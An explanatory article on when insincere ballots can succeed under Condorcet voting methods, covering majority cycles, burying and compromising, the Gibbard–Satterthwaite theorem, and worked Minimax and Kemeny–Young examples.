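# When insincere ballots help under Condorcet voting methods

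## Ranked ballots, majority cycles and insincere voting

A Condorcet method is a voting method that elects the candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head, whenever there is one. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher who studied this approach. Each voter ranks all the candidates on a single ballot, and these rankings determine the result of every head-to-head contest.

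The many Condorcet methods elect the same candidate whenever one beats each of the others head-to-head, but they can elect different candidates when none does. Elections with no such candidate seem to be rare. However, voters can sometimes deliberately cause this situation by misreporting their rankings, and sometimes they gain by it.

### Margins, Condorcet winners and cycles

The ballots of all the voters together make up a profile. Foley and Maskin (2025), a law professor and an economist who favour Condorcet voting, use a profile with three candidates on a left-right line: Blue on the left, Purple in the middle, Red on the right. With 100 voters it looks like this:

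| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 45 | Red, Purple, Blue |
| 25 | Purple, Red, Blue |
| 30 | Blue, Purple, Red |

To find candidate A's margin over candidate B, count the voters who place A higher and subtract those who place B higher. Purple's margin over Red is 55 − 45 = 10, and its margin over Blue is 70 − 30 = 40. A candidate with a positive margin over every other candidate is the Condorcet winner, so Purple is the Condorcet winner here.

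Other methods can elect a different candidate. Purple has only 25 first places, the fewest of the three. A plurality election, which goes to the candidate with the most first places, would elect Red. An instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places until one is left, would also elect Red, because Purple is removed first and Red then beats Blue by 70 to 30. Not everyone agrees that the Condorcet winner ought to win. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda preferred a points system in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them. The total is the candidate's Borda score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters in which the Condorcet winner beats the nearest rival by 11 to 10, but the rival has the higher Borda score, 44 against 38.

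Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. The smallest example has three voters, with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a loop, called a majority cycle. The loop arises even though each voter's own ranking is orderly, because a different pair of voters makes up each majority.

With an odd number of voters, a profile without a Condorcet winner always contains a majority cycle. No head-to-head contest can tie, so every candidate must lose to somebody. A chain that goes from any candidate to one who beats them, then to one who beats that one, and so on, must eventually return to a candidate already in it, because there are finitely many candidates. With an even number of voters, a profile can also lack a Condorcet winner because two leading candidates tie.

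Every Condorcet method needs a further rule for when there is no Condorcet winner. Some methods compare the sizes of the defeats, some eliminate candidates with low scores, and some fall back on a different method. Past ballots suggest that election officials would seldom have to apply this rule. Foley and Maskin cite a study of the 185 US ranked-choice elections between 2002 and 2022 in which no candidate had a majority of first places. All but two had a Condorcet winner. As they point out, though, none of those elections used a Condorcet method, so the ballots cannot show how people would rank the candidates if a cycle could help them.

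### Manipulation, burying and compromising

A sincere ballot gives the voter's true ranking, and any other ballot is insincere. Manipulation occurs when voters get an outcome they prefer by casting insincere ballots. It is called coalitional manipulation when several voters do this together. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) defines a profile as open to coalitional manipulation if some voters could change their ballots and elect a different winner whom they all truly prefer to the old one. The coalition can be any size, and all other ballots stay fixed. The manipulation rate is the share of elections, in a dataset or a probability model, in which some coalition could manipulate.

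Large groups of voters rarely coordinate as closely as manipulation would require, so *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) treats the manipulation rate mainly as a measure of regret, meaning how often voters see after the election that they could have had a better result. After the French presidential election of 2002, for example, left-wing voters found that voting together for the main left-wing candidate would probably have kept out the main right-wing candidate. *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* (Durand, Mathieu and Noirie, 2016) uses this election to explain why the mere possibility of manipulation can damage trust in a voting method.

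In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage distinguishes two ways of misreporting preferences. Compromising means ranking an acceptable candidate higher than one truly does, to make that candidate win. If the election between Red, Purple and Blue used plurality, Red would win with 45 first places, but if Blue's 30 supporters put Purple first, Purple would win with 55. Burying means ranking a strong rival lower than one truly does, to make that rival lose. Burying can work under Condorcet methods, but not under plurality, where only first places count. Green-Armytage shows that it can't work under instant runoff either.

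In the same election under a Condorcet method, Red's 45 supporters could bury Purple by reporting Red, Blue, Purple. Blue would then beat Purple by 75 to 25, while Red would still beat Blue by 70 to 30 and Purple would still beat Red by 55 to 45. These results form a cycle, although the voters' real preferences do not. A method that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is narrowest would pick Red, whose only loss is by 10 votes, so the burying would succeed. Under a method that picked Blue, Red's supporters would get their real last choice.

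### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves open

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and independently the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, proved a theorem about methods that choose a single winner from rankings without using chance, let voters submit any ranking, and allow at least three different candidates to win. Under any such method, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or there is some profile in which at least one voter gets a preferred winner by casting an insincere ballot. The theorem does not apply when there are only two candidates, and a sincere ballot is then always best under simple majority voting.

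The theorem establishes that such a profile exists, but not how often one occurs, how hard it is for voters to recognise and exploit it, or how much they gain.

Later work has gone some way on frequency. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, study methods that treat all candidates alike, under impartial culture, a model in which every voter draws a ranking at random, all rankings being equally likely. With *n* voters and *q* candidates, *q* being at least four, a single voter can manipulate with probability at least

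10⁻⁴ · ε² · *n*⁻³ · *q*⁻³⁰,

where ε measures how far the method is from a dictatorship. As an estimate of frequency this is useless: for four candidates and a thousand voters it comes to less than 10⁻³⁰. What matters is its shape. The bound shrinks only as a power of *n* and of *q*, and not exponentially, so opportunities cannot become vanishingly rare in the sense that matters to a computer scientist. For three candidates, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) contains a similar result: even a random misreport by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the method is close to a dictatorship or almost never elects more than two of the candidates.

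Under the same model, if coalitions can be of any size, the manipulation rate of several major methods, including one Condorcet method, tends to 1 as the electorate grows. De Panafieu and colleagues attribute this result to a 1996 paper by Kim and Roush. If at most *B* of the *n* voters may manipulate, the probability is of the order of *B*/√*n* for many standard methods, according to work by Xia that Durand summarises. Ten manipulators among a million voters would then have a chance of roughly one in a hundred, up to a constant factor. All these figures assume an electorate with no shared opinions, which many researchers regard as close to the worst case. A manipulation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who may manipulate and where the profiles come from.

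Research on how hard it is to manipulate a voting method has focused most on instant runoff. Deciding whether anyone can manipulate it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the number of candidates grows. The best exact algorithm for coalitions that de Panafieu and colleagues cite takes time proportional to *q*!·*n* for *q* candidates and *n* voters. The factor *q*! is the number of possible rankings, which is 120 for five candidates and about 479 million for twelve. This complexity offers little protection in a race with few candidates, and Isaksson and colleagues conclude from their bound that it can never hide manipulation completely. But de Panafieu and colleagues also mention experiments in which the effort of working out an advantageous ballot seems to have discouraged voters from trying.

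The theorem doesn't measure how much a voter gains, because it uses only rankings, which don't record how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. It treats a voter who replaces a hated winner with a tolerable one the same as a voter who replaces the winner with a candidate they like only slightly more.

### Why no misreport installs a better Condorcet winner

Condorcet methods have a partial defence against insincere voting, because voters who prefer another candidate to the sincere Condorcet winner cannot make that candidate a Condorcet winner by changing their ballots. Suppose C is the Condorcet winner on the sincere ballots, and some voters who prefer D to C vote insincerely to elect D. They already rank D above C, so changing their ballots cannot increase the number that do. If everyone else's ballots stay the same, C still beats D by at least the original margin, so D is not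 a Condorcet winner.

Suppose the altered ballots had a Condorcet winner other than C. A Condorcet method would have to elect that candidate, and the manipulation would succeed only if the manipulators preferred that candidate to C. But by the count just given, any candidate they prefer to C still loses to C, so that candidate cannot be a Condorcet winner. A successful manipulation against a Condorcet winner must therefore leave the ballots with no Condorcet winner, which with an odd number of voters means a majority cycle. Durand and colleagues trace the result to Hervé Moulin's work of 1978, and Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) give the short proof for a single voter in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*.

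In the example with Red, Purple and Blue, Purple would beat Red by at least 55 to 45 however Red's 45 supporters ranked the candidates, but those supporters could make Purple lose to Blue. Any successful manipulation that replaces a Condorcet winner C with a candidate D whom the manipulators prefer must work the same way. C has to stop beating somebody, and it cannot be D, because the manipulators already rank D above C. So at least one manipulator must bury C by reporting some third candidate E above C, despite truly preferring C to E. Ranking D higher without changing how C compares with the other candidates leaves C the Condorcet winner.

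If every profile had a Condorcet winner, no voter or group of voters could manipulate a Condorcet method. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) show in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* that, with an odd number of voters, allowing even one profile with a cycle can make manipulation possible.

Voters whose opinions fit a left-right line can still produce a majority cycle by voting insincerely. When each voter likes candidates less the further they stand from a favourite on a common line, and the number of voters is odd, sincere ballots always produce a Condorcet winner. In the example, all 100 voters hold opinions that fit the line from Blue to Red, but Red's supporters can still cast the ballot Red, Blue, Purple, which doesn't fit the line because it puts the middle candidate last. Durand and colleagues stress that the safety result for such electorates holds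 only if the rules also confine the ballots to rankings that fit a line fixed in advance.

### Three voters whom no Condorcet method can satisfy

Durand and colleagues use an example with three voters to show that no way of resolving cycles always protects a Condorcet winner from insincere voting. Voter 1 ranks the candidates A-C-B, voter 2 ranks them B-C-A and voter 3 ranks them C-A-B. C beats both A and B by two votes to one, so C is the Condorcet winner and every Condorcet method elects C. Voter 1 would rather have A. If voter 1 buries C by reporting A-B-C, the ballots become A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, which form the cycle described earlier. If the method then elects A, voter 1 gains.

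A method that elects B or C in that cycle escapes this particular trap and falls into another, because the cycle looks the same from all three sides:

| Winner in the cycle | Sincere rankings of voters 1, 2, 3 | Condorcet winner | Profitable misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A-C-B, B-C-A, C-A-B | C | Voter 1 reports A-B-C |
| B | A-B-C, B-A-C, C-A-B | A | Voter 2 reports B-C-A |
| C | A-B-C, B-C-A, C-B-A | B | Voter 3 reports C-A-B |

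Some candidate must win the cycle, if necessary by a tie-break, and whoever it is, one of the three rows applies. In each row, a single voter moves the Condorcet winner from second place to last and gets their first choice elected. *The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* alone would not have shown this, because it does not identify the vulnerable profile, which might already have contained a cycle. The conclusion is old, and *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) cites work from 1976 onwards for the fact that no single-winner method that always elects the Condorcet winner is immune to manipulation.

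Adding voters does little to prevent manipulation. The profile that Brandt and colleagues add to their safe collection consists of the same three-voter cycle plus pairs of voters with opposite rankings, such as A-B-C and C-B-A. The two ballots in each pair cancel out, so the margins do not change. The rows of the table therefore work for any odd number of voters, though only in an electorate so evenly divided that one vote decides every contest. Durand and colleagues instead replace the three voters with three groups of about equal size, so a whole group has to misreport together. Adding candidates makes no difference either, provided they are placed suitably on the ballots.

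The case of four voters and three candidates is an exception. A ballot can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle (a voter who ranks X above Y and Y above Z cannot also rank Z above X), so four ballots supply at most eight agreements. A cycle needs nine, because each step requires a strict majority of three voters. Some candidate is therefore always undefeated, and a method can always elect an undefeated candidate when there is no Condorcet winner. As the count showed, D still loses to C after any manipulation. Under this method, D therefore never wins, and no Condorcet winner is at risk.

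### When the sincere ballots already contain a cycle

A manipulation needs to create a cycle only if the sincere ballots produce a Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters sincerely rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the method elects A. Voter 2, whose last choice is A, can compromise by reporting C-B-A instead. This removes the cycle, because C now beats both A and B by two votes to one. C is then the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet method must elect it.

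In larger electorates, a coalition can always make the same move when the number of voters is odd and there is no Condorcet winner. Whoever wins loses head-to-head to another candidate, so a majority of voters prefer that other candidate. If they all rank this candidate first, the candidate beats everyone and any Condorcet method must elect them. Durand and colleagues note that nearly all common methods, Condorcet or not, give an informed majority this power. All Condorcet methods are therefore open to coalitional manipulation whenever an odd number of voters sincerely produce a cycle. Their manipulation rates can differ only because of profiles in which a Condorcet winner exists and some group of voters sets out to bury that candidate.

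## Close races between three candidates: where one voter can gain

A single voter can change the result only when the race is nearly tied. In *Condorcet Methods are Less Susceptible to Strategic Voting*, Wang, Cuff and Kulkarni work out which near-ties between three candidates give such a voter a reason to cast an insincere ballot. Their manuscript is undated, but it was probably written between 2012 and 2016. Wang, Sturm and colleagues (2012) gave a three-page conference paper on the same theme, *Condorcet voting methods avoid the paradoxes of voting theory*, and Wang (2016) covers the main results again in a Princeton dissertation, *Quantitative Analysis of Strategic Voting in Anonymous Voting Systems*. The manuscript uses the template of the journal *Social Choice and Welfare*, which does not appear to have published it.

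### Elections as points

Voters can rank three candidates in six ways, so an election can be described by six numbers, the shares of voters who cast each ranking. Wang and colleagues treat these shares as the coordinates of a point. A voting method divides the space of points into regions, one for each winner. Changing one ballot among *N* moves the point slightly, which can change the result only if the point reaches or crosses a boundary between two regions. A voter who can change the result this way is pivotal.

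For methods that use only head-to-head results, the outcome depends only on the shares of voters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These three shares are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Cutting the cube at one half in each direction gives eight smaller cubes. The majorities form a cycle in the two where all three shares are above one half or all three are below it. Each of the other six has a Condorcet winner.

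Among Condorcet methods, Wang and colleagues study Kemeny–Young most closely. For each possible ranking of the candidates, it counts the pairs that each ballot puts in the opposite order, and it elects the top candidate of the ranking with the fewest disagreements in total. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, two rank them C-A-B and two rank them B-C-A. The ranking A-B-C disagrees with each of the last four ballots on two pairs, for a total of 8 disagreements. C-A-B and B-C-A have 10 each, and the other three rankings have 11 or 13, so A wins.

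In this example, A beats B 5 to 2, B beats C 5 to 2, and C beats A 4 to 3, forming a cycle. A has the narrowest defeat. With three candidates, Kemeny–Young always elects the Condorcet winner or, if there is none, the candidate with the narrowest defeat. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, therefore has the same winner except in ties.

### Which boundaries a voter can exploit

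Under plurality, suppose A and B are tied and C is well behind. Voters who put C first cannot elect C, but any of them can break the tie by voting for their second choice. Under Borda count, even more voters can gain. If A and B have 100 points each and C has 70, a C-B-A voter gains by reporting B-C-A, which compromises on B. An A-B-C voter gains by reporting A-C-B, which buries B. Four of the six kinds of voter can gain here. The other two, A-C-B and B-C-A, cannot because they already rank the leaders as far apart as a ballot allows.

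Wang and colleagues prove that under these two methods, every profile with a pivotal voter is either manipulable or next to one that is. Some of these profiles aren't manipulable because the pivotal voters could only change the winner to a candidate they like less. For example, if A leads B by two Borda points, an A-B-C voter could make B win, but a voter who prefers B to A can close the gap by only one point.

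Kemeny–Young has two kinds of boundary. The first separates rankings that differ only in the order of one pair, such as A-B-C and B-A-C. The boundary between these two lies where A and B tie head-to-head. Nobody can gain there, because voters who prefer B to A already rank B above A.

The second kind of boundary separates rankings that are two swaps apart, such as A-B-C and C-A-B. It lies inside a cycle, where C's margin over A equals B's margin over C, so A and C have equally bad defeats. A voter who prefers C to A can help C by changing the contest between B and C. In the seven-voter example, A, the last choice of the B-C-A voters, is winning. If one of them reports C-B-A, C's defeat by B shrinks from 5–2 to 4–3, and A and C tie. Wang and colleagues break ties at random, and count a tie between A and C as an improvement for a voter who would otherwise get A. Rankings three swaps apart never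 share a boundary, because the reverse of the ranking with the fewest disagreements always has the most.

Under Kemeny–Young, a single voter can exploit a boundary if and only if it separates rankings two swaps apart. All such boundaries lie in the two cubes where the majorities form a cycle.

By the general test in Wang's dissertation, a boundary between two winners is safe if and only if no ballot changes that keep those two candidates in the same order can move the election across it. Wang and colleagues overstate the contrast with other methods when they list instant runoff among those that lack safe boundaries. Under instant runoff, the boundary between A and B is safe by this test when C has far fewer first-place votes than either, because C is eliminated first and the final depends only on how voters order A and B.

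They also extend their conclusion to all Condorcet methods, which is only partly right. No Condorcet method lets one voter gain at the boundary between one Condorcet winner and another. Under Kemeny–Young, a Condorcet winner who falls into a cycle by narrowly losing one pairwise contest usually still wins, because that defeat is the narrowest in the cycle. A method with a different fallback may elect somebody else as soon as the cycle appears, in which case one voter can gain by burying at the edge of the cyclic region.

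The theorem also leaves out points where three rankings are tied or almost tied. These include the three-voter elections in the previous section, in which the Condorcet winner beats each rival by a single vote. Cuff, Kulkarni and colleagues state on *Voting Research*, a website about the same project, that no voter has an incentive to exaggerate whenever the vote identifies a Condorcet winner. With three candidates and Kemeny–Young, the one exception is a winner who beats both rivals by exactly one vote, which is very rare in a sizable electorate.

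### How often a pivotal voter gains

In a large electorate a lone voter is almost never pivotal, so the plain chance of gaining from an insincere ballot shrinks towards zero under any sensible method. To compare methods, Wang and colleagues use the conditional incentive:

conditional incentive = (probability that a random voter can gain by an insincere ballot) ÷ (probability that a random voter is pivotal)

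The simulations estimate the chance that a voter who can change the result has a reason to do so with an insincere ballot. Each simulated election has 10,000 voters, who all draw their rankings from the same fixed set of probabilities. The table lists the eight sets used and the head-to-head results they imply.

| Chance of A-B-C, A-C-B, C-A-B, C-B-A, B-C-A, B-A-C (%) | Expected head-to-head results | Borda | Plurality | Kemeny–Young |
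|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | All tied | 0.271 | 0.218 | 0.083 |
| 20, 20, 18, 18, 12, 12 | A beats both | 0.247 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 20, 15, 15, 15, 20, 15 | A ties both, B beats C | 0.260 | 0.201 | 0.094 |
| 18, 18, 17, 17, 15, 15 | A beats both | 0.264 | 0.201 | 0 |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 20, 20 | A ties B, both beat C | 0.237 | 0.134 | 0 |
| 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 15 | A beats both | 0.263 | 0.201 | 0 |
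| 20, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14 | A beats both | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0 |
| 20, 15, 18, 17, 15, 15 | C ties both, A beats B | 0.262 | 0.201 | 0.162 |

For the Kemeny–Young figure in the last row, Wang and colleagues moved half a percentage point from B-A-C to A-B-C, which leaves both of C's ties in place.

The fifth row gives the clearest comparison, because A and B are in a dead heat under all three methods and C is well behind. About one in four pivotal voters can gain under Borda, about one in seven under plurality, and none under Kemeny–Young.

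The zeros follow from the theorem and a result about large deviations. When A is the expected winner, a close result is unlikely, but if one happens, it almost certainly happens in the most likely way. In a large electorate, it is enough to find the point on any boundary that is easiest to reach from the expected shares and check who can gain there. For the rows where A beats both rivals, that point is an ordinary head-to-head tie.

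In the three rows with nonzero figures for Kemeny–Young, at least one candidate is expected to tie both rivals. These electorates lie at a corner where the winning regions meet the cyclic cubes, so chance alone puts some samples in a cycle. For the third and eighth rows, this should happen in a little under a fifth of elections with 10,000 voters. Wang and colleagues' formula for very large electorates gives zero in the first and third rows, but they derive it only for expected shares that lie off every boundary, and the shares in these rows lie on boundaries. They describe the adjusted electorate in the last row as off the boundary and close to an exploitable one, but by their own definition of the head-to-head shares, C ties both A and B exactly, so this electorate is also at a corner.

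None of the eight electorates has a cycle in its expected results, although according to the theorem, cycles are where insincere ballots are a danger. A scaled-up version of the seven-voter example would have given Kemeny–Young a worse figure. Leaving out cycles is defensible if real preferences seldom form them, but the zeros depend on that choice.

A high conditional incentive need not lead to a bad winner. Wang's dissertation also studies voters who keep revising their ballots in response to noisy information about everyone else's. In this model, as the electorate grows, Borda count almost always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists, while plurality almost always elects the instant-runoff winner.

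### The 2012 survey

Wang and colleagues surveyed opinions on the 2012 US presidential election to see where real preferences fall. They collected 1,650 valid responses, each scoring up to 11 politicians, and converted the scores into rankings. None of the 165 possible groups of three candidates contained a majority cycle. If there are no ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so the majority preferences put all 11 candidates in a complete order. Barack Obama came first under Kemeny–Young, plurality and instant runoff, and Mitt Romney came first under Borda.

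All but a few of the 165 groups were closer to a safe Kemeny–Young boundary than to an exploitable one. Under Borda, some groups lay along the boundary between the two leading candidates, where a single voter can gain the most from an insincere ballot.

The 165 groups come from the same respondents, so they are much weaker evidence than 165 separate elections. The sample was also unrepresentative. Cuff and colleagues recruited people through Google advertisements, a New York Times blog, a volunteer panel in Mercer County, New Jersey, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they paid 10 cents a response. Registered Republicans made up 89% of the blog's respondents, probably because the advertisement there featured Republican candidates. Many people also left disliked candidates blank, although the instructions said that a blank meant "no opinion". The researchers left a ballot out of a head-to-head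 contest if it lacked a score for either candidate, which may have made unpopular candidates look stronger than they were.

These flaws matter less for finding cycles than for predicting an election. Cuff and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in each of the four polls, though Romney won two and Obama the other two. But, as with the US ranked-choice ballots, nobody could gain by creating a cycle, so the survey shows only that sincere preferences produced no cycles.

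### Single-peaked preferences

Cycles would be rare if most voters saw the candidates along one political line. Preferences that fit such a line, peaking at each voter's favourite, are called single-peaked. According to Weymark (2011), the economist Duncan Black showed that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority comparisons select the median of the voters' favourites and nobody can gain by misreporting. A voter whose favourite is left of the median can move the median only by claiming a favourite to its right, which makes the result worse for that voter.

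With three candidates in the order A, B, C, no voter ranks B last, which rules out the rankings A-C-B and C-A-B. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is then impossible, because everyone who prefers A to B must rank the candidates A-B-C, and if they are a majority, A also beats C. The opposite cycle is impossible for the same reason. Sincere elections therefore fall outside the two cyclic cubes, which contain every boundary that a lone voter can exploit under Kemeny–Young.

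But ordinary ballots allow all six rankings, and the protection holds only if the rules also restrict ballots to rankings that fit a line fixed in advance. Durand and colleagues note that Blin and Satterthwaite discussed this condition in *Strategy-proofness and single-peakedness* (1976) for Black's method, which elects the Condorcet winner, or the Borda winner if there is no Condorcet winner.

Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011) prove a more general limit in *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness*. If every voter's preferences fit some common line, but the rules do not use a preset ordering of the candidates, then only a dictatorship is immune to manipulation by individuals and groups.

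Voting methods can avoid this if everyone agrees on the line. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studies methods in which voters report only their favourite, so they cannot bury anyone. Officials could instead collect full rankings and always elect the middle candidate in a cycle of three, so that burying that candidate would achieve nothing. An outer candidate who is the sincere Condorcet winner is safe too, because more than half the voters must rank that candidate first. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, prove a more general result of this sort for majority rule when coalitions can cast ballots outside the permitted set of preferences. In a public election, however, somebody would have to declare officially which candidate is in the middle, and the rules would then treat the candidates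 unequally.

### Larger groups and more candidates

The boundary theorem covers one voter at a time, but a group can change the margins by much more. In the race between Red, Purple and Blue, Purple beats Red by 10 votes and Blue by 40, so no single voter can change the winner. But 26 of Red's 45 supporters could bury Purple under Blue, turning Purple's 40-vote win over Blue into a 12-vote defeat. Red would then win under Kemeny–Young, because its only defeat is by 10. The group's ballots would move the election across a safe boundary into the cyclic region, and then across an exploitable boundary.

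In *Condorcet Completion Methods that Inhibit Manipulation through Exploiting Knowledge of Electorate Preferences*, Potthoff (2014) considers manipulation by groups of like-minded voters and finds that Kemeny–Young is as easy to manipulate as Borda in some profiles. Potthoff also argues that ordinary rankings cannot prevent such manipulation even when the true preferences contain no cycle, and so proposes ballots that collect more information. In one version, voters also rank the candidates as they think the whole electorate would.

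The restriction to three candidates also matters. Safe boundaries still exist with four or more, since a head-to-head tie between two candidates who beat everyone else depends only on how voters order those two. But each additional candidate gives voters another one to bury a strong rival under. Kemeny–Young and Minimax can also elect different candidates once there are four, so the theorem's description of the exploitable boundaries does not carry over from one method to the other.

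## Minimax: burying the majority's choice

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no losses, so it always wins. Simpson in 1969 and Kramer in 1977 proposed the method independently, after Duncan Black had described it in 1958 without recommending it. It had few advocates until 2017, when the computer scientist Andrew Myers made it the default on his Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a website for private elections and polls. He cited an earlier version of Darlington's *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (2018) as his main reason.

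Some versions of minimax measure a loss by its margin, others by the number of voters who prefer the opponent. If every voter ranks every candidate, both measures pick the same winner.

Under Minimax, only each candidate's worst result counts, so a candidate can win despite losing every head-to-head contest. In one of Darlington's examples, with 605 voters, candidate D loses to each of three rivals by one vote. The rivals beat one another in a cycle by more than 200 votes each, so D wins. Darlington at first defended this result, but later recommended choosing only from the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. This change doesn't prevent burying in a three-candidate race, because any cycle there includes all the candidates.

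### A burying plan that succeeds

Suppose 100 voters have these sincere rankings:

| Voters | Sincere ranking |
|---|---|
| 48 | B-A-C |
| 35 | A-B-C |
| 17 | C-A-B |

A beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 83 to 17, so A is the Condorcet winner. B's 48 supporters already rank B first, so they cannot improve B's result against A. But they can bury A by reporting B-C-A:

| Contest | Sincere ballots | After the burying |
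|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52–48 | 52–48 |
| A against C | 83–17 | 35–65 |
| B against C | 83–17 | 83–17 |

The pairwise majorities now form a cycle. The largest losing margins are 30 for A, 4 for B and 66 for C, so Minimax elects B, although 52 voters prefer A to B.

The plan works even if a quarter of B's supporters vote sincerely. Each voter who switches from B-A-C to B-C-A lowers A's margin over C by 2. After 36 switches, A loses to C by 6, which is worse than B's loss of 4.

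In any three-candidate race, A's loss to C is worse than B's loss to A exactly when more ballots put A last than first. This is because the ballots ranking A above B are those with A first plus the C-A-B ballots, and the ballots ranking C above A are those with A last plus the same C-A-B ballots. A has 35 first places here, so B's supporters must put A last on 36 ballots. For the same reason, burying Purple, who had 25 first places, took 26 voters.

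A popular Condorcet winner is much harder to bury. In an example from Green-Armytage, 49% of voters support a right-of-centre candidate, 48% a left-of-centre candidate and 3% a left-wing candidate. The left-of-centre candidate is the Condorcet winner, and the right-of-centre voters can elect their own candidate by burying the winner. But all 49% must take part, because if one percentage point of them votes sincerely, the two leading candidates tie.

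In the 100-voter election, A's own supporters cannot undo the damage, because they already rank A first. C's supporters can do so by compromising. If 14 of the 17 report A-C-B, A has 49 first places against 48 last places and wins. These voters gain too, because they prefer A to B. Green-Armytage proves that a Condorcet winner always has a defence of this kind. If every voter ranks that candidate first, no group that prefers another candidate can change the result, because the group is a minority and the remaining majority still ranks the Condorcet winner first. However, this defence requires many voters to cast insincere ballots themselves.

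### How the same plan can elect the last choice

Now suppose A's 35 supporters rank the candidates A-C-B instead of A-B-C. On the sincere ballots, A still beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 83 to 17. If B's 48 supporters again report B-C-A, C beats A by 65 to 35, as before, but now also beats B by 52 to 48. C is then the Condorcet winner and is elected, although B's supporters sincerely rank C last.

A poll of favourites would show the same totals in both elections, 48, 35 and 17. Polls that match A against each rival would not help either. B's supporters need to know how B would do against C, which depends on the second choices of A's supporters. They do not need an exact count, because if all 48 bury A, B wins if at least five of A's 35 supporters rank B second. With four, B and C tie, and with three or fewer, C wins.

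A's supporters can also cause this outcome deliberately. If they are A-B-C voters and respond to the burying of A by burying B, the ballots are identical to those that elected C. Carrying out this threat would hurt both camps, 83 voters in all, because C is their last choice. The threat protects A only if B's supporters hear of it in time and believe it.

### When the Condorcet winner is safe

Durand derives a condition under which no such plan can succeed. A candidate's tally against an opponent is the number of voters who rank the candidate above that opponent. When every voter ranks every candidate, Minimax elects the candidate whose lowest tally is highest.

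Suppose A wins and a coalition wants to elect D instead. Everyone in the coalition prefers D to A, so everyone who prefers A to D votes sincerely. This limits both candidates' tallies:

- D's tally against A cannot exceed the number of voters who truly prefer D to A, so D's lowest tally cannot exceed it either.
- A's tally against any candidate E is at least the number of voters who truly prefer A to both D and E. These voters prefer A to D, so they are outside the coalition and keep ranking A above E.

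A is a pair-safe Condorcet winner if, for every rival D and every rival E,

(voters who prefer A to both D and E) > (voters who prefer D to A).

D and E may be the same candidate, and then the condition means only that A beats D head-to-head. A pair-safe winner is therefore always a Condorcet winner, and Minimax elects A on the sincere ballots. Whatever a coalition for D reports, A's lowest tally stays above D's lowest tally, so D cannot win. This holds for every D, so Minimax is immune to coalitional manipulation when there is a pair-safe winner.

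In the 100-voter election, the condition fails when D is B and E is C, because 35 voters prefer A to both but 48 prefer B to A. With three candidates, preferring A to both rivals means ranking A first, so A would need at least 49 first places to meet the condition. The same condition determines whether a coalition can manipulate plurality, where its best plan is for everyone who prefers D to A to vote for D. So in a three-candidate race, Minimax is safe whenever plurality is safe.

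With more candidates, a pair-safe winner can have very few first places. Durand gives a profile with 19 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A-B-C-D |
| 6 | B-A-C-D |
| 5 | C-A-B-D |
| 6 | D-A-B-C |

Only two voters rank A first, but at least seven prefer A to any given pair of rivals. A's opponents don't agree on a replacement, so at most six voters prefer any single rival to A.

The proof uses only one property of Minimax: D cannot win if A's lowest tally is higher than D's tally against A. Durand shows that several other Condorcet methods, including Split Cycle, have this property, so a pair-safe winner protects them too. In Durand's model of a large electorate, some voters share one ranking and the rest rank at random. Such a winner almost certainly exists in this model if more than one seventh of voters share the ranking.

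Pair-safety is sufficient for immunity but not necessary, as Durand shows with 11 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | B-A-C |
| 4 | A-C-B |
| 2 | C-A-B |

A beats B by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2. A is not pair-safe, because only four voters rank A first and five prefer B to A, yet no coalition can succeed. B's five supporters cannot elect B, because the other six voters all rank both A and C above B. Whatever B's supporters report, the Condorcet winner is either A or C, whom they like less than A. C's two supporters cannot elect C, because C gets at most 2 votes against A, while A always gets at least 4 against either rival. If they bury A, they elect B, their last choice.

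The 100-voter election where the plan elected C has the same three rankings, and it is immune too. The pair-safe condition compares 35 with 48 in both 100-voter elections because it does not depend on how A's supporters order B and C.

Green-Armytage's exact test does account for this, by counting the votes a plan lacks. B's worst result is against A, where 52 voters oppose B, and B's supporters cannot reduce that number. B therefore wins if at least 53 ballots rank some candidate above A and at least 53 rank some candidate above C. C's 17 supporters already rank C above A, so the coalition must supply 36 more ballots. If A's supporters vote A-B-C, 35 ballots already rank B above C, which leaves 18 to supply. Each B-C-A ballot counts towards both targets, so 36 manipulators are enough.

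If A's supporters are A-C-B voters, nobody outside the coalition ranks B above C, so the coalition would have to supply all 53 ballots itself, and it has only 48 members. It could also try to make C lose to A, but that would require 18 members to rank A above C and 36 others to rank C above A, or 54 members in total.

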